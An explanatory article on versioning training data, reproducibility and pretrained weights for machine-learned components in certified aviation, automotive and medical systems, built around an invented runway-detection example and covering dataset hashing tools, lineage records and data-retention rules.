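# Version control for machine-learned components in safety-critical systems: training data, reproducibility and pretrained weights

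## Why a learned component is hard to put under version control

A machine-learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices want to use such components where a fault could injure people. Those industries track what a product consists of through configuration management, in which engineers identify every file and document that defines the product, give each one a version, approve fixed sets of versions, control changes to them and archive the result. Version control in the narrower sense, which is storing the history of a project's source files with a tool such as Git, is one part of configuration management.

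A trained component is mostly a file of numbers, which is easy to store and label with a version and a checksum (a short value computed from the file's contents). It is harder to establish where the numbers came from, produce them again, or predict how a change will affect them. For written software, the source code and the compiler make all of this possible. A trained component has no source code in that sense, and what takes its place is bulky, scattered and sometimes held by another organisation.

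### Configuration management in airborne software

Airborne software offers a detailed model of version control. Its standard is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, publishes as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. The rigour it requires depends on the software's design assurance level, which ranges from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

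Suppose a supplier writes a program that warns the crew when the aircraft drifts from its assigned altitude. The configuration items include the requirements, design, source files, test cases and results, and executable, each with its own identifier. NASA's software engineering handbook also includes tools and data among the items to manage. When a set of items passes review, the supplier freezes specific versions as a baseline, such as version 3 of the requirements and version 12 of the source. Any later change starts from that baseline and produces a new one, leaving the original unedited.

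Say an airline then finds that the warning comes two seconds late. The supplier opens a problem report against the baseline. Engineers write an impact analysis that identifies the requirement at fault, the source files that implement it and the tests that cover it. A change control board approves the change, the engineers edit the files and rerun the affected tests, and the supplier releases a new baseline. Load control makes sure that this exact release goes into the aircraft. NASA describes configuration audits as checks that the developers built the planned product.

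Suppliers also archive life-cycle data so that they can retrieve it whenever someone needs to duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify the software, according to *软件配置管理流程 SOFTWARE CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT PROCESS*, a bilingual copy of the standard's text. Regenerating means rebuilding the executable from the archived source with the archived compiler and build settings. Suppliers therefore keep two lists. A Software Configuration Index lists the items in the release, and a Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index lists the compilers, test tools and other software used to produce it. *Software Configuration Management*, a textbook chapter on this practice, says the work runs "from the cradle to the grave". For an aircraft, that can mean decades, which is longer than most compiler vendors support a product.

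Regeneration also supports part of the safety argument. If a rebuild produces the same executable, bit for bit, the supplier has good evidence that the archived source is the source of the program in the aircraft, so whatever reviewers established by reading that source also applies to the program.

### How training sets the weights

An invented runway detector serves as an example here. A camera in the nose of a small passenger aircraft films the approach, and a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each frame so that a display can show the crew whether they are lined up. The crew still flies the aircraft, and the detector has design assurance level C. Its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant to work in, is daylight approaches to paved runways. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes a real project of this kind among its use cases,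 a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean.

The developers of the runway detector start by downloading an image model that another organisation trained on millions of everyday photographs. They replace its final layer with one that outputs corner positions, then train the whole network further on 60,000 photographs of approaches to 40 airports. The numbers in the downloaded model are called pretrained weights, and the further training is called fine-tuning.

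A neural network is a long formula that turns the pixels of an image into an output. The NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of number that shape it. Parameters, mainly the weights, are learned from the data during training. Hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or training iterations, are settings that control how the model is built and trained.

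In supervised training every example has a label, the correct answer. For the runway detector, an annotator has marked the true corners on each photograph. Training then repeats a short loop. The program takes a small batch of photographs, computes the network's outputs with the current weights, and measures the distance between outputs and labels with a formula known as the loss. It works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Then it moves every weight a little the other way:

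new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A random number generator sets the order of the photographs, the initial values in the new final layer, and any random cropping or brightening. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers.

Even a model with a single weight shows how much the result of training depends on things outside the code. Its output is *w·x* and its loss is ½(*w·x* − *y*)², so the gradient is (*w·x* − *y*)·*x*. The two training examples are *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, both with label *y* = 2. If *w* starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first example moves the weight to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.52. Small changes to the inputs of the run, such as the starting weight or the order of the examples, give a different final weight.

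| Run | Weight after two steps |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.52 |
| The two examples in reverse order | 0.56 |
| Second label entered as 1 instead of 2 | 0.32 |
| Starting weight of 1 instead of 0 | 1.06 |

The same program produced all four numbers. Over many more steps, the three runs with correct labels would all settle near 1.2, because this model has only one best setting. A deep network has millions of weights and many settings that fit the training data about equally well, so runs that diverge early usually end with different weights.

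Developers train the model on only some of their photographs. They hold back validation data to tune the model and test data to judge the finished one. EASA bases its assurance approach on three separate and independent sets. After training, the developers freeze the weights and convert the network to run on the aircraft's processor, often at lower numerical precision than in training.

### What determines the result

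Each item below can change the function that ends up in the aircraft. The right-hand column shows what a Git repository typically holds for each one when a team uses Git as it would for ordinary software.

| Item | In the runway detector | What source control usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Photographs as they came off the camera | Nothing, or the path to a folder |
| Labels | Corner positions from the annotators | Often nothing; the annotation tool has its own database |
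| Preprocessing | Cropping, resizing, brightness correction | The script, without the processed images |
| Splits | Which photographs serve for training, validation and test | The code that draws the split, sometimes the list |
| Training code | Network structure, loss, training loop | All of it |
| Settings | Step size, batch size, number of passes | Whatever the team wrote into a file |
| Seed | Order of photographs, initial values of the final layer | The number, if someone set one |
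| Libraries | Training framework and the numerical routines beneath it | Names and versions, seldom the binaries |
| Hardware | Type and number of graphics processors | Nothing |
| Starting weights | The downloaded image model | A name or web address |
| Conversion tools | Software that compresses and compiles the network | Their settings at best |

An avionics engineer would find some of these rows familiar. An environment index already covers compilers and build tools, so libraries and conversion tools clearly belong in it. Hardware fits less well, because a training run on a different graphics processor can round its sums differently and produce different weights, whereas a well-controlled compiler normally produces the same executable on any suitable machine.

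The data, labels, splits and starting weights are the closest thing a learned component has to source code, but they have no established place in a repository. The repository can also be misleading about them. The training script may be unchanged between two releases even though an annotator has corrected 900 labels, or the owner of the image model has replaced the file at the same address.

Even with a complete record of every row of training data, changes would be hard to control. In the altitude program, engineers can trace a changed line back to a requirement and forward to a handful of tests. If the runway team adds 2,000 photographs of snow-covered runways and retrains, nearly every weight changes, and comparing the old and new files does not show which approaches the new release will handle differently. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi,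 Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) attribute the difficulty to the weights, which people cannot interpret and so cannot link directly to requirements. They add that the usual measure of test thoroughness, the share of code that the tests exercise, loses its value here because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%.

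### What aviation has worked out so far

The industry described these gaps in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint statement of concerns that SAE International issued as AIR6988 and EUROCAE published as ER-022. It reviews existing software, hardware and system standards and assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation to the FAA, contrasts the existing standards' assumptions with the way learned models are made. The standards rely on requirements and models that people write, designs that people can read and audit, and source code that traces to a function. A machine produces a learned model's detailed design from data, and that design does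 not trace directly to the function's purpose.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. These actions follow a W-shaped development process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing against them up the right. The W adds a V for learning. In the version that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe for the coming industry standard, the first V covers the component's requirements, data management, training and verification of the trained model. The second V covers the model's implementation in software or hardware, integration and further verification.

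The middle of the W is the delicate point for version control because the component changes form there. One team finishes with a trained model in its training software, and another team has to build the deployed model from it, ideally using a model description that does not depend on any particular tool. If the two teams' records do not link the trained model to the deployed one, the evidence from the first V may concern a different function from the one in the aircraft. EASA also calls parts of the process highly iterative. Each pass through the runway data can produce a new dataset, split and set of weights, so the developers have to decide which of dozens of candidates to record as baselines.

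EASA says developers should treat models like any other software, with strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service. It largely leaves the method to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint on applying EASA's guidance, points out that the agency sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them.

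Current guidance also covers only a narrow class of component. The draft industry standard is limited to supervised training done offline, before the component enters service, and to models that do not adapt in use. The FAA likewise distinguishes static "learned" systems from adaptive "learning" ones and will approve the learned ones first. This restriction makes configuration management possible, because a model that kept adjusting its weights in flight would no longer match its baseline. To update a frozen model, developers train again offline and replace one static model with another, as Agogino and colleagues describe.

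Learned items are also restricted to less critical functions. EASA will at first accept none at level A or B, citing limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for the hardest objectives. The draft standard likewise allows nothing above level C for aircraft. For ground-based air traffic systems, which use separate scales, SAE International and EUROCAE set the limit one grade higher than EASA did in its 2024 paper. Early practice has stayed below these limits. Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance for a small level D neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

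None of this is final yet. The draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that closed in April 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the text to wider review that August. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in mid-2027.

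EASA's own regulation is also pending. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would follow for individual aviation domains. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. A developer starting the runway detector today would work from drafts and have to agree the details with the regulator case by case.

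### Three questions for the runway detector

EASA and the FAA differ in emphasis, but both give the developers reason to keep the 60,000 photographs. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and its objective CM-01 applies configuration management to learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard dwells on the development process at the expense of evaluating the deployed artefact. But the FAA's own list of properties to demonstrate includes two that developers cannot check without data: precision, meaning agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data, and data completeness, meaning coverage of the valid inputs.

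Developers who use weights trained by someone else can archive the downloaded file and its checksum, but they probably cannot obtain the millions of photographs used in training, the labels, or the settings of the original run. For that part of the component, they have something closer to an executable than to source code. Fine-tuning adjusts the original weights but does not replace them, so a flaw in them could remain in the version used in the aircraft.

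It is hard to know exactly what function a learned component computes, and hard to retest it after a change. Frozen weights and a fixed network structure define a formula completely, but the aircraft's processor may give slightly different answers because of rounding. Tests cover only a tiny share of the images a camera could produce. A new release retrained to handle snow may have a better average score than the old one, yet misplace the corners of a dry runway that the old release marked correctly.

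## How a dataset is versioned and traced to a model

To compare two releases of the runway detector, its developers have to know exactly which photographs and labels went into each. A folder name such as "approaches_v3" is not enough, because anyone with access can change a file without renaming the folder. Data versioning tools instead compute a dataset's identifier from its contents, so the identifier changes when the contents do.

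### From single files to a dataset identifier

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same value, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a value.

Suppose the team keeps each photograph in one file and its corner positions in another, 120,000 files in all. A program computes the hash of every file and writes a manifest, a text file with one line per item giving its path and hash. It sorts the lines by path, because the same files in another order would produce a different manifest. Then it hashes the manifest itself, and the result identifies the whole dataset:

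dataset identifier = H(path 1, H(file 1), path 2, H(file 2), …, path 120,000, H(file 120,000))

Suppose an engineer notices that the annotator of photograph 31,207 mistook the edge of a taxiway for the edge of the runway and put a corner at pixel column 412 instead of 455. The engineer corrects the number in the label file. The file's hash changes from 52ab to e90d (invented values, cut to four characters), so one line of the manifest changes, and the dataset identifier changes from a41f to 08c3. The identifiers do not show what changed, but comparing the two manifests reveals the line that differs.

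Data Version Control (DVC) is an open-source tool used alongside Git. According to DVC's *Internal Directories and Files*, it hashes each file in a folder, lists the hashes and paths in a manifest, and then hashes the manifest. DVC keeps the data in a separate store, with each file named by its hash, and Git keeps only a small text file containing the manifest's hash. An engineer who checks out an old commit can then have DVC fetch the matching data.

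For very large collections, even the manifest becomes unwieldy, and a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, splits it into parts. The runway team could write one manifest for each of its 40 airports and a top manifest that lists their hashes. Correcting the label then changes only that airport's manifest and the top one. To find the difference between two versions, a program compares the 40 hashes and then about 3,000 lines for one airport, instead of 120,000 lines.

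lakeFS, a versioning system for large object stores, uses a two-layer tree of this kind. It groups objects with neighbouring paths into ranges and names each range by a hash of its records. A top-level file lists the ranges and stands for the whole repository at one moment. Each record's hash combines the path with an identity for the contents, which can itself be a SHA-256 hash:

record hash = h(h(path) ‖ h(identity))

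where ‖ means that the program joins the two values end to end. From storage inventories of two early customers, in which 5–20% of the blocks changed each day, lakeFS expects a commit to reuse at least 99% of the previous commit's blocks if a team makes 20 commits a day.

A hash depends only on a file's bytes. If an annotation program saves a label file with different spacing, the dataset gets a new identifier even though the labels are the same, so it helps to settle the file layout before starting. DVC currently supports only the MD5 hash function for the files it tracks, and researchers showed in 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. MD5 still detects accidental changes, but someone who prepares such a pair in advance could later swap one file for the other without changing the hash. A safety team that uses DVC can also keep its own list of SHA-256 hashes.

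### From the dataset to the model, and back

The dataset identifier becomes useful once the team stores it with everything else that went into a training run. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, plan separate stores for datasets, metadata, code, software environments, experiments and finished models at a particle physics laboratory. With the contents spread over so many places, a record of identifiers has to hold them together. For the runway detector before and after the label correction, it might look like this:

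| Item | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset identifier | a41f | 08c3 |
| List of training, validation and test photographs | 5d20 | 5d20 |
| Code commit | 9be7 | 9be7 |
| Settings file, including seeds | 3f62 | 3f62 |
| Environment image (operating system, libraries, tools) | c815 | c815 |
| Starting weights | 77d0 | 77d0 |
| Resulting weights | e2b9 | 14ac |

The training program should write this record itself, from the files it actually opens. An engineer who fills in a form after the run may copy the identifier of the dataset the team meant to use.

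With such records the team can also trace an error to the models it affected. Suppose the team discovers the bad label after training 30 candidate models on 14 versions of the dataset. An engineer searches the 14 manifests for the hash 52ab and finds it in six. The model records show that 11 candidates used one of those six versions. The engineer then looks for models whose starting weights match the resulting weights of any of the 11, and finds two more. The team had fine-tuned both on corrected data, but from weights that the bad label had influenced.

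The list of splits shows which effects to check for if photograph 31,207 was labelled wrongly. If the photograph was in the training set, the label affected the weights. If it was in the validation set, the label may have affected which candidate model the team chose. If it was in the test set, the label did not affect the weights but made the reported score slightly wrong.

This search can miss the bad label because training programs often read processed files instead of the originals. For example, a script might shrink photographs to a quarter of their width and scale the corner positions to match. The bad label is then in the training data under a different hash, so a search for 52ab won't find it. The team therefore needs dataset lineage, a record that links each processed file to its original and to the script that made it.

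### What to record besides the files

A hash identifies a photograph but doesn't record how it was taken. The operational design domain largely determines what else the team needs to know. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for the agency, describes the domain as the source of requirements for data collection and preparation. The runway team can show that its photographs cover daylight approaches in haze or low sun only if it has recorded the airport, runway, date, time and weather for each one. It also needs the camera's serial number, lens and firmware version, so that it can find every photograph taken by a camera later found to have had a misaligned lens.

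Details such as lighting and weather are hard to recover later. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assessed a level D system that recognises military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The project kept its model and dataset under version control, but some of the metadata did not record lighting or weather, which lowered the dataset's score.

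Labels depend on the instructions as well as the annotators. An early version of the instructions for labelling runways might ask for the corners of the paved surface, and a later one for the corners of the painted markings, several metres away. Label files made under the two versions look the same. The team needs to record the instruction version, the annotator and any reviewer for each label so that it can separate the two sets of labels or recheck one person's work.

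Filtering can remove far more data than it keeps. Suppose the 60,000 photographs come from 2,000 recorded approaches, each lasting three minutes at 30 frames per second. The recordings contain 10.8 million frames, and the team kept about one in 180. A rule that discards blurred frames may also discard most of the frames that show haze, so the record should include the filtering script, its thresholds and the list of rejected frames.

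To reproduce the random changes made to photographs during training, known as augmentation, the team needs the augmentation code, its settings and its seeds. If the team adds images from a flight simulator, it also needs the simulator version, the scenery database, the scenario files and the rendering settings, since a scenery update can move a runway marking even when the team's own files stay the same.

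The split between training and test sets needs to be stored as an explicit list. Many teams store only the code and random seed that produced it, which works until the dataset grows. If the developers add 2,000 snow photographs and split the data again with the same seed, the shuffle changes and some photographs from the old test set move into the new training set. The next release then gets an inflated score because it is tested on images used to train it. One remedy is to hash the name of each approach and assign it to the test set if the hash ends in a certain digit, for example. Adding new approaches then never moves old ones between sets. Splitting by approach also keeps near-identical neighbouring frames in the same set.

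Each photograph's metadata, such as the airport name, can go into a small file with its own line in the manifest. Correcting an airport name then produces a new dataset version, just as correcting a label does.

### Copies, shared storage and recipes

The simplest way to keep old versions is to copy the whole dataset each time. At 5 megabytes a photograph, the first version takes 300 gigabytes. If the team makes 20 versions, each adding 2,000 photographs and correcting some labels, full copies of all 20 take about 7.9 terabytes.

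Deduplicated storage keeps one copy of each distinct file and lets many manifests refer to it. The last version has 98,000 photographs, which take 490 gigabytes, and the 20 manifests add well under one gigabyte. DVC and lakeFS store data this way. Deduplication compares whole files, so the saving depends on how the team packs its data. If all the photographs are in one archive file, correcting one label inside it produces a new 300-gigabyte object.

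Dataset versions can't share stored images if processing changes every image. For example, a script might turn each photograph into ten half-megabyte crops, and the team might adjust the script for every version, changing every crop. The team can instead store a recipe, which consists of the originals plus the code, settings, seeds and environment that regenerate the crops. With a 10-gigabyte environment image for each version, the recipe needs about 200 gigabytes.

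| Method | Original photographs, 20 versions | Processed crops, 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 7.9 TB | 7.9 TB |
| Deduplicated storage | 0.5 TB | 7.9 TB |
| Recipe | Not possible | 0.2 TB, plus the originals and computing time |

When dataset versions share stored files, losing one file damages every version that refers to it, so backups matter more. lakeFS never alters a stored object but can delete it during a cleanup, so the team has to set cleanup rules that keep every version belonging to a baseline.

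A recipe works only if it still runs and produces the same files. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tested this on public projects that use DVC. They picked 40 cases that looked easy to rerun, with no need for external data or a network, and tried to run the relevant processing steps before and after a change. Only three cases completed with consistent results. Four gave different outputs when they ran the same version twice. Others lacked a data file or a software package, or stopped with an error. The three-minute limit on each run and the switch to a standard Python version may explain some of the failures, but most of the projects had not recorded enough to run elsewhere.

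For the runway detector, a recipe alone is a poor way to preserve a released dataset. Eight terabytes fit on a single hard disk, and the team has to keep only the crops behind actual releases. Recipes make more sense for discarded experiments, or for simulators that produce petabytes. Even then, the team can store hashes of the original output, which take almost no space, to check whether a regenerated dataset matches. The full recordings of the approaches are harder to preserve because they would take about 54 terabytes and no recipe can recreate them.

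### What current tools and formats record

lakeFS (2025) took over the DVC project in November 2025 and intends to keep it as a separate tool for smaller datasets. Both tools store the data itself. MLflow, an open-source tool that logs training runs, mostly records facts about a dataset and a pointer to its source. Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, now at version 1.1 with MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). Datasheets are an older form of documentation, written for people. As Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, describe them, they cover a dataset's composition, collection process, intended uses and licensing.

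| Tool or format | Records | Leaves to the team |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Hash, size and number of files; source repository and revision of imported data | Sensor, site, annotators, labelling instructions |
| lakeFS | Full contents at each commit; committer, time, message; free key and value pairs | What to put in those pairs |
| MLflow | Name, digest, source, column types, row count, role in the training run | Keeping the data |
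| Croissant | Name, address, size, format and checksum of each file; licence; splits | Keeping the data; linking it to a model |
| Datasheets | Written answers about origin, contents and use | Hashes, and any link to an exact version |

A team could store a dataset of photographs in DVC, describe it in Croissant, log each run in MLflow and write a datasheet for reviewers, since none of these replaces the others. The dataset identifier then has to appear in all four.

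MLflow's digests do not always cover the data. For a metadata-only dataset, MLflow hashes the name, source and column types, but not the contents. For evaluation datasets, MLflow's source code computes a hash from the number of rows, the first five rows and the last five, although a comment in the same file puts the number at 20. If the runway team loaded its labels as one long table, correcting row 31,207 would leave this hash unchanged. Users can also supply their own digest. If they give no source, MLflow records the location of the code that created the dataset. Databricks' *Log Inputs*, which documents the same kind of record, notes that the source may not reproduce the dataset exactly if someone transformed the data before logging it. A safety team can avoid most of these problems by computing the manifest hash separately and supplying it to MLflow as the digest.

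Croissant has moved closer to what a lineage record needs. *Croissant* (2024) states that datasheets and similar documents mainly serve human readers, and it adds a vocabulary that software can process. Google Research's *Croissant* lists data labelling and the data life cycle among the subjects this vocabulary covers. In version 1.1, MLCommons (2026) added machine-readable provenance and usage policies. A machine-readable record can still be wrong; for instance, an example in MLCommons's version 1.0 specification gives a 32-character value for a SHA-256 checksum, which should have 64 characters. A length check would catch that mistake, but a program has to recompute the checksum from the file to catch a wrong value of the right length.

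### How complete the records are in practice

The best recent evidence comes from the same study by Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, who examined 38,083 commits in 714 public DVC projects. In DVC, a developer can divide the work into stages, such as cropping, training and evaluation, and declare the files that each stage depends on. DVC then reruns only the stages whose declared files, parameters or commands have changed. In the study, this avoided 83.4% of stage executions. However, if a developer omits a dependency, DVC can leave an outdated result in place.

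Of 3,969 stages that run a Python program, 54% failed to declare at least one piece of the project's own code that they used. In 3.3% of commits, DVC would have reused the result of a stage whose code or configuration had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The researchers checked 40 of these events by hand and confirmed a real undeclared dependency in 36, but the change plausibly altered the output in only 14. They estimate that in about 1.2% of all commits, DVC would have reused a result that the change had plausibly made out of date. Counting changes to software libraries as well raised the share of commits with a possibly outdated result from 3.3% to 13.2%.

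In the runway project, this could happen if the cropping script called a shared brightness function that was not declared as a dependency. If an engineer changed that function, DVC would detect no change in the declared files, and training would use the old crops. The model record would then pair the new code commit with images made by the old code, so its lineage would be false even though every hash was correct.

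The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the DVC project it uses to value homes. Until August 2024, the project did not list its stages' scripts as dependencies, so DVC would not detect changes to them. In January 2024, a developer corrected one line in the script that computes fairness statistics for the valuations, and DVC would have kept the old statistics. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found reuse of outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers declared the scripts, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

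The researchers reduced this problem by having a program find the code that each stage imports and add it to the declarations. The share of commits with outdated reuse fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. The projects studied were public, and such projects include coursework and hobby work, so industrial teams may do better or worse. But a safety team could run the same kind of check on its own project before approving a baseline.

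Records of training data become less complete once a model leaves the project that made it. Jewitt and colleagues studied Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing trained models, as it stood in August 2025. Their sample included every model that at least one user had liked, plus the models from which those derived. Of these 152,246 models, they could link 39,942 (26%) to at least one training dataset, even counting datasets declared only by an ancestor. About a fifth of the dataset names they collected did not match any dataset on the site. An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training data.

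Links between models are unreliable as well. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reviews several studies of the site and reports that user-supplied tags are often inconsistent or missing, and that many models derive from a few base designs without consistent versioning. The runway team's image model could easily come from such a site, and the team would then usually be unable to trace a bad label back past the download.

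## Whether training data must be archived from the start

A lineage record can show that a particular photograph was used to train a model, but nobody can look at the photograph again unless the team kept it. European aviation guidance calls for developers to keep the data itself. The EU's AI Act, US guidance on medical devices and the standards for cars focus more on records about the data, which take up far less space and are easier to keep for a long time. Whichever rule applies, the team has to decide early what to keep, because it learns which photographs it needs only after it has chosen a model, and by then it may have deleted some of them.

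### What EASA expects developers to keep

EASA's objective CM-01 applies every principle of configuration management to the life-cycle data of a learned component. EASA lists reproducibility and "archiving and retrieval, and retention period" among these principles. It suggests that developers comply by managing as configuration items the collected data, the training, validation and test sets used for the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data.

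Because EASA mentions only the datasets used for the frozen model, the runway team can eventually delete a dataset used only for discarded candidate models. But it cannot safely delete any version until it has frozen a model. EASA does not limit "collected data" in the same way. Read literally, the term covers the full recordings of every approach, not just the photographs the team selected. EASA might accept the selected photographs plus a list of the rejected frames, but the team would be wise to get that agreement before deleting the recordings.

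EASA gives no length for the retention period. DO-178C gives none for ordinary airborne software either and ties retention to airworthiness requirements.

EASA's treatment of later changes is a reason to keep data for a long time. If the runway team moves to a newer version of its training framework, EASA does not expect it to collect or label new data, and the team can take credit for the original work. However, the training objectives apply again, so the team needs the old dataset to retrain. If the team only moves the detector to a new processor, it does not have to retrain, but it must still measure the deployed model's performance on the test set.

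Both changes also reopen objective DM-08, a final check that the training, validation and test sets meet the data requirements and that the test set covers the whole operational design domain. EASA notes that developers can complete this check only after they have verified the deployed model on its target hardware. A team that deleted its training data when training ended would therefore have trouble getting even the first approval.

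### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act classes AI in the safety components of many regulated products as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it deals with data and documents in separate articles. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also manage where the data comes from and how it is collected, labelled and cleaned, but the article does not require them to keep it afterwards.

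The EU AI Act's retention duty applies to documents. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents, including the training data's provenance and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the labelling and cleaning methods. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 17 requires written procedures for data storage and retention but lets the provider set the retention period.

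The Act comes closest to a duty to archive data in Article 74, which gives market surveillance authorities access to the datasets where they need it for their work. A provider that had deleted its data could not grant that access. But the article sets no period for keeping the data, so it is a weak basis for a fixed retention period. The Act requires deletion in one situation, when providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

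These requirements do not apply yet. A text from the Council of the EU shows that most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices.

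One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which give a provider that follows them a presumption of compliance. By October 2026 only one was out, on quality management. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) outlines how a provider might work under the finished set. The provider would have to document the provenance and quality of its test data and update its safety argument whenever it retrained a model or changed a data pipeline.

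The Act applies to aircraft and cars indirectly. Under Article 108, aviation rule-makers must take account of Articles 8 to 15 when they write their own rules. Those articles cover data governance and technical documentation, but the ten-year retention period is in Article 18, which is not included. EASA wrote its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to Articles 8 to 15. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight training company, describes the proposal's requirements as high-level and independent of any technology.

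The second, domain-specific proposal seems more likely to set a retention period in years. EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected, and these already have their own record-keeping rules. Comments on the proposed third issue of the concept paper closed on 12 August. In its September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA again listed configuration control and controls on data collection and labelling as parts of AI assurance. For now, EASA can apply the concept paper to a single project through a certification review item, a document that settles how an applicant will deal with a new issue. The runway team could set its retention period in that document.

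### Medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe in their applications how they collected, cleaned, annotated and stored their data, and how they kept the test data independent of the training data. Manufacturers submit this description to the FDA but generally keep the images or measurements themselves.

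The retention period comes from the FDA's general quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. They require manufacturers to keep quality records for at least the lifetime of the device, and at least two years after its release. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a training dataset as part of the design record, but the rules do not mention training data.

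For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, treats a dataset much like an engineered part, with its own life cycle of requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It builds on ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, which requires manufacturers to be able to identify and reproduce their work products, and the conditions under which they made them, at any time. If a dataset counts as a work product, a manufacturer can hardly meet this requirement without either the data or a working process for recreating it. Both standards are voluntary, although car makers often require their suppliers to follow ISO 26262.

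| Source | The data itself | Records about the data | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, CM-01 | Configuration items to archive | Required | Left to the project |
| AI Act, 2024 text | No explicit duty to keep; authorities can ask for access | Required | Ten years for documents |
| FDA draft guidance and quality rules | No explicit duty to keep | Recommended in the application | Device lifetime, at least two years, for quality records |
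| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | Managed over a life cycle; work products reproducible | Required by the standard | Left to the manufacturer |

### Evidence about development and evidence about the product

EASA and the FAA weigh two kinds of evidence differently, and this affects how much data a developer needs to keep. Evidence about the development process shows that the team collected suitable data, labelled it correctly and trained the model as planned. Evidence about the deployed model shows how it behaves. EASA and the draft standard ARP6983 set many objectives for the process. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing from an industry perspective, report that the FAA is therefore concerned that the draft neglects the deployed model.

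The FAA's concern is reasonable because the runway team could have a flawless record of its data and training, then introduce an error when it converts the model for the aircraft's processor. Only an examination of the deployed model would reveal that error. EASA's emphasis is also reasonable, since a detector could pass every test because the test photographs closely resemble the training photographs, and only the development records would reveal the resemblance.

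The FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The definitions of these characteristics imply that developers need data for all six, though not always the original training data.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | The modelling data with its labels |
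| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Examples from both |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Labelled examples that the model has not seen |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Labelled examples |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | Realistic inputs, without labels |
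| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by the modelling data | The modelling data, or detailed metadata |

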